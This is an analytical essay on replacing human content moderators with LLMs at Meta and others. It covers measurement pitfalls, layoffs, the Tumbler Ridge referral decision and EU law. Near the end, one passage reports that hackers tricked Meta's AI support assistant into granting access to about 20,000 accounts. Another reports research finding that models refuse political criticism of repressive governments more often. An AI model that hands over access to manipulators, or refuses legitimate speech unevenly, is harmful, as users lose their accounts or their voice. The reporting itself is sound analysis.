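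| Test scores improve, but audits find as many misses as before | The test labels repeat the model's mistakes or leave out what it allows | Test on randomly sampled items that people labelled without seeing the model's answer |
| The measured violation rate jumps after reviewers receive new training | The labelling standard has changed | Have people relabel an old sample under the new standard |

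Explaining why reversal rates differ between languages requires an audit. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 24.7% of automated actions on Facebook content in Maltese, 23.1% in Italian and 20.6% in Spanish, but only 6.3% in Irish and 5.9% in Slovenian. Staffing doesn't explain the pattern, since Meta had far more reviewers for Spanish than for Maltese. A low rate may mean that the system makes few mistakes or that few people appeal. The mix of content also affects the rate, because Meta restores nudity far more often than hate speech.

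A small audit can also fail to show a real improvement. If retraining halves the misses in the earlier example, auditors can expect to find three violations in 3,000 messages instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the improvement reliably would take about 23,500 messages in each audit.

At Pinterest, staff distrust a sudden rise in the measured rate of violations, because false positives inflate it when violations are rare. They rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts check the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

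Meta's estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) attributes the apparent rise largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that affected how they labelled the samples. In the same report, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure violations. By the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. A change in how Meta labels its samples could also lower the estimate, and Meta could measure that effect by relabelling the late-2025 sample with the new method.

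## Which decisions should stay with people

Meta is using LLMs to make moderation decisions as well as to measure violations. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms to review content. It would deploy each system only once it consistently performed better than the company's existing methods. Meta also published some early test results.

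| Task | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Stopping scammers who trick people into giving away their login details | Caught 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as many violations as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Finding accounts that impersonate celebrities | User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% |
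| Finding scam advertisements | Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% |

Only the result for sexual solicitation compares the AI with people on both violations found and mistakes made. The login figure doesn't include honest messages that the system blocked, and people may report impersonators less often for reasons unrelated to the AI. Meta also says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but coverage doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

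### Half of the review requests

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of the requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to human reviewers. Meta expected AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), goes further than the reported plan. The 90% applied to tasks, and only for some content, so it gives little indication of how many people would lose their jobs.

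The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to better quality. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to Muse Spark, its own model. heise adds that the LLMs' training data included past decisions on appeals by the reviewers Meta is replacing.

The moderation plan overlapped with a wider attempt to replace Meta's own employees with AI, which Reuters describes in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off the planning for a second wave in November, after a staff revolt and internal data suggesting that AI agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains. The plan covered many kinds of office work, so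 its failure is not evidence that LLMs moderate badly. But the 8,000 jobs lost in May included some in the teams that deal with abuse, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a report by the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that campaigns on internet rights.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. They said that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Another said it had become much harder for users to reach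 someone who could help, even if they knew a person at Meta.

The same report cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month, but the group can record only the cases it learns about, and better-known groups receive more reports. Similarly, the employees' accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes occurred and that some teams had too few people to correct them, but not that mistakes became more common overall.

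Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the company gave the same two figures in June. Either the November statement repeated an older result, or both averages were the same after five months of further work.

### Job cuts at TikTok and in Spain

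Elton reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London as it moved towards AI. Former moderators have since brought a legal claim alleging that the company dismissed them to stop them from forming a union, shortly before a planned vote on recognition. TikTok denies this and says the cuts are part of a reorganization.

A similar dispute is under way in Barcelona. Telus, a contractor that moderated for Meta, cut 2,062 jobs there in 2025 because that contract had ended. In September 2026 a small union asked a court to cancel the redundancies, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The union alleges that the layoffs were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had started legal action over pay discrimination based on language and origin.

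The courts in these cases must decide why the companies dismissed people, and could do so without examining whether AI moderates well. The number of jobs lost is also a poor measure of automation. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the companies are moving some of the work elsewhere as well as relying more on AI.

### "Fewer mistakes than humans"

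To count mistakes, Meta needs labels that it treats as correct. In its account of the tests, it says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This standard is reasonable, but it favors a model that has learned those reviewers' mistakes.

Suppose ordinary reviewers and a model each get 100 of 1,000 test posts wrong, and the expert labels are wrong on 50. The reviewers repeat 20 of the experts' mistakes, and the model repeats 27, perhaps because similar decisions were in its training data.

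| | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| True mistakes that match the expert label, so count as correct | 20 | 27 |
| Correct decisions that differ from a wrong expert label, so count as mistakes | 30 | 23 |
| Measured mistakes | 110 | 96 |

The model appears to make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers, although it is exactly as accurate as they are. The entire difference comes from seven posts in 1,000. Meta's result may well reflect a real improvement, but imperfect reference labels could also produce a gap this small.

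The average could also hide worse accuracy in some languages. Suppose 90% of the test posts are in English, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8% for those posts but rises from 10% to 15% for the rest. The overall rate is then 8.7%, again 13% lower, even though people who write in other languages face 50% more mistakes than before. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could both be correct.

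An average can hide differences between policies in the same way. If sexual solicitation accounted for a fifth of all mistakes before the change, a 60% reduction there would lower total mistakes by 12%. That would be nearly all of the average improvement, with almost none in hate speech, satire and everything else. Meta may not have used the same tests for the two figures, so this only illustrates how the average could have arisen.

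Whether an LLM moderates better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. A contractor with 30 seconds per post, a new recruit and a specialist who can look up local slang will have very different error rates. An LLM could easily do better than the first two and worse than the third. If a company has cut its review teams, the remaining reviewers may make more mistakes because they are rushed, which makes the LLM look better even if its answers haven't changed.

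Meta's published error rate for removals can't show whether LLMs moderate better than human reviewers. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content that the company has acted on. Two people may check an item, with a third to break a tie. By this measure, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in mid-2026, much the same as in late 2025. But suppose reviewers used to make 20% of all removals and were wrong in 10% of them. If LLMs took over half of this work and made 13% fewer mistakes, the overall error rate would fall by only 0.13 percentage points. The published averages are too coarse to show a change that small in either direction. They also cover only removals, so they can't be used to test the claim that the LLMs find 10% more violations.

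### Mistakes that repeat

Two systems with the same error rate can do different kinds of damage. Suppose 10,000 posts fall into 100 groups of 100 similar posts, such as jokes that use the same reclaimed slur. Human reviewers wrongly remove about ten posts from every group, while a model wrongly removes every post in ten groups and none in the other 90. Both make about 1,000 mistakes, but the model leaves users unable to post anything in those ten groups.

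The second pattern is harder to correct on appeal. When a reviewer wrongly removes a post and a different person hears the appeal, the user has a 90% chance of winning, assuming the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If the model wrongly removed the post and also decides the appeal, the user will lose every time. Technical faults have a similar effect. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

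A second opinion from another company's model may not be independent either. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published research on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests for political criticism concerning repressive governments more than twice as often as those concerning more democratic ones. The Board tested what the models would write, not which posts they would remove, but if the same reluctance affects moderation, companies that use different models could remove the same dissidents' posts.

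On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to find than scattered ones, and a company can correct it everywhere by changing the model or its instructions. Reviewers also share mistakes, especially when they have had the same training. So Meta would have to compare its errors to find out whether they have become more alike.

The Board's co-chairs urged Meta to publish its tests and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues made this request in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Six kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the claim:

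- **Full counts for each language and policy.** These should include violations found, violations missed, harmless posts removed and harmless posts allowed, for both the LLM and the reviewers.
- **The origin of the correct labels.** The labellers should not have seen the LLM's answers or supplied its training data, and Meta should say how often they disagreed.
- **The comparison group.** Readers need to know how experienced the reviewers were, how long they had for each post and what context they saw.
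- **The model and the date.** A result for Gemini doesn't necessarily hold for Muse Spark.
- **Random samples from the live service.** These have to include posts that the system allowed.
- **The overlap between mistakes.** Meta could group similar posts and report how many groups had very high error rates before and after the change.

With this evidence, people could accept the claim for some languages and policies and reject it for others. That would be more useful than one average, because the company has to decide whether to use an LLM for each kind of content separately.

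### Tumbler Ridge

Keeping a decision with people does not guarantee a good one. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge.

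The sources for the main events differ in strength.

| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The systems flagged the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI's own statements |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged leaders to alert Canadian police | A Wall Street Journal report in February 2026 |
| After the ban | The user opened a second account | OpenAI, which found it after the attack |
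| February 2026 | OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, then told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for referrals | OpenAI's own statements |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police | Altman's published letter |

Victims' families have sued OpenAI in Canada and the United States, alleging that the company knew the user was planning an attack and that its leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to inform the police. The Journal's report supports part of the second allegation, since it describes employees who favoured a referral and leaders who decided against it. It does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew an attack was coming.

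OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had considered a referral but found no credible or imminent planning in the account. It also said it had to weigh privacy and the distress that an unexpected police visit could cause young people and their families.

This decision could have come about because reviewers underestimated the danger in the conversations, or because they correctly applied a rule that was too strict. Better training would help only with the first problem. In the second case, an accurate LLM that followed the same rule would have made the same decision.

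OpenAI's later changes mostly address its rule for referring accounts. A user no longer has to state a target, a method and a time before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases, and the company has set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

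Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act differently, or they might have filed it with the earlier concerns and taken no further action. The ban did not prevent the attack, and it left OpenAI unable to monitor the account that had worried its staff.

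### How many people to report

A single disaster is a poor basis for setting the threshold for reporting users, because people see the case the company missed but not the thousands of similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody. Suppose three reviewers each examine the same 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. Each reviewer would report half of the real threats and 5% of the harmless users, and their mistakes are unrelated.

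| When the company tells the police | Real threats reported, of 20 | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three reviewers want to | 10 | about 70 |
| Any one reviewer wants to | 17 or 18 | about 1,420 |

The second rule would give much more weight to internal dissent like that at OpenAI. It would catch seven or eight more real threats but report about 1,350 more harmless people, or 180 for each extra threat. If the police could stop only one in five of the attackers they heard about, there would be about 900 needless reports for each additional attack prevented.

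Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a school shooting, but a needless report can bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or leave a police record that affects the person later. Users who know that a company might report them may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including users who would have accepted advice to get help. The table leaves out this last harm because it affects people whom the company never reports.

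A company has options between referring a user to the police and doing nothing. A reviewer who is unsure could send the case to an outside expert on threats within hours, or the company could show the user where to get help. When the user is a child, the company could tell the parents about some concerns, though that would be dangerous if the parents were the problem. These steps make sense when one reviewer is worried and the others are not.

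Companies also need to learn whether their referral decisions were right. A company that refers a user may never hear what the police found, and one that decides against a referral usually learns that it was wrong only if there is an attack. Companies would therefore have very few reliable labels for the decision that matters most. Police could tell them whether each report was useful, although privacy law would limit what they could share. Until companies have more of these labels, they can't show that an LLM makes better referral decisions than people do.

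### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act allows a platform to remove a post without any person seeing it, but the platform must give the user a reason and disclose that it used automated means. Article 20 sets a stricter rule for complaints, which the platform must decide under the supervision of qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means". Users can challenge a decision free of charge for at least six months, and so can people whose reports of illegal content the platform rejected.

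These duties have applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since 17 February 2024, though small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

Article 20 leaves room for very different practices because the Act does not specify how much time reviewers need or whether they should see the model's answer. One platform might have an experienced reviewer read each complaint afresh. Another might show a reviewer the LLM's verdict and expect a decision within five seconds. The second platform could claim that a person was involved, but reviewers who see a wrong verdict often accept it, so the user might gain little.

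People could properly review every complaint without an enormous workforce. Meta received 2.25 million complaints about Facebook removals in the EU in half a year. If each took five minutes to review and a reviewer worked 1,600 hours a year, about 235 people could decide them all. Language coverage and busy periods would raise that number, but Meta had more than 30 times as many reviewers for EU languages in 2025. The cost of human review is therefore a much weaker argument for automating appeals than for automating first decisions.

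Article 18 of the Act separately requires any hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The crime may already have happened or be likely to happen, but it need not be imminent. This looks like a lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025. Article 18 didn't apply in Canada, and lawyers disagree about whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

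The EU's AI Act sets rules for how people should oversee AI systems, but mostly for uses it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice signs of malfunction, override their output and stop them. It also lists automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

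The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and some police work, but not ordinary content moderation. An LLM that removes Facebook posts therefore doesn't have to meet Article 14's human oversight requirements simply because it moderates speech. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For most moderation decisions in the EU, the complaint rule in the Digital Services Act remains the more important protection.

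### Where automation helps

Without an LLM, many posts would get no review at all, especially in languages with few or no reviewers, so even a mediocre LLM could be an improvement. An LLM can also check a post within seconds, before many people have seen it, and Meta says it can add capacity in any language when demand rises.

Aswad and colleagues want independent oversight, but they also think better models could remove fewer posts by mistake, explain decisions to users more clearly and spare reviewers some of the worst material. Meta's plan prioritizes automating repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their methods. Automating the graphic reviews is easy to defend because the work harms reviewers. The case for automating drug and scam reviews depends on how quickly Meta notices new tactics.

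The same paper warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes can be disastrous where human rights are at stake. APC makes a related argument about South Asia and other regions where online abuse has led to offline persecution. It points to X, where hate speech rose after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and cut its safety teams. One campaign group found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58%, and of those for transgender people by 62%. But X also reinstated banned accounts and changed its attitude to moderation, so those figures can't isolate the effect of losing staff. APC acknowledges that human moderation also had serious faults, including chronic understaffing and slow appeals.

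Meta's experience with customer support shows the risk of giving AI control over valuable things. In March, Meta began letting an AI assistant help people who could not log in. Hutchinson reports that by June, hackers had tricked the assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A platform can usually restore a wrongly removed post, but someone who takes over an account can read its private messages and defraud the owner's friends before anyone notices.

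### A division of the work

Whether to leave a decision to a person should therefore depend more on how easily someone can undo a mistake than on how difficult the case looks. It should also depend on whether the decision requires facts outside the post and whether anyone independent will check it. The table applies these tests to common decisions.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
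| Whether a post is spam or a copy of banned material | Software | Volume is very high, and most mistakes are easy to reverse if appeals work |
| The first decision on other posts | An LLM, where random samples in that language show that it does at least as well as reviewers | Fast decisions limit harm, and accuracy differs between languages |
| An appeal against a removal | A person who has not seen the model's verdict | The same model would probably repeat its mistake |
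| Disabling an account permanently, or handing over access when the owner's identity is in doubt | A person | The user can lose an income, contacts or private data |
| Reporting a user to the police | Trained people with access to an outside expert | The facts are incomplete and the consequences are hard to undo |
| The labels used to test models | People working independently of the model | A model can't reveal mistakes that its own labels share |
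| What the policy should allow | People who answer publicly for it | The choice is between different people's interests, so there is no correct label to learn |

Meta's plans match much of this table. The company reserves policy, the evaluation of its models, final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, and reports to law enforcement for people. People also usually decide appeals over single posts, according to the Financial Times, but Meta did not include these in the examples it gave in March of decisions it will keep with people. EU law requires human supervision of these appeals, but elsewhere it is up to Meta whether to provide it.

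A formal promise to keep people in charge has little effect if too few of them remain. If an LLM takes over half of a team's cases and the company cuts the team by two-thirds, each remaining reviewer has 50% more cases. Those cases are probably harder, because the LLM handles the easy half. If they also take twice as long on average, each reviewer's workload triples. Reviewers in that position will either build up a long queue or start accepting the model's answers.

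Companies also can't quickly reverse cuts to their language teams. They can switch off an LLM in a day, but replacement reviewers need training, and a specialist who knows the politics and slang of a small country may be hard to replace at any salary. It would be safer to run the LLM alongside a language team for several months, compare the decisions of both with independent labels from random samples, and reduce the team only if the LLM does well.
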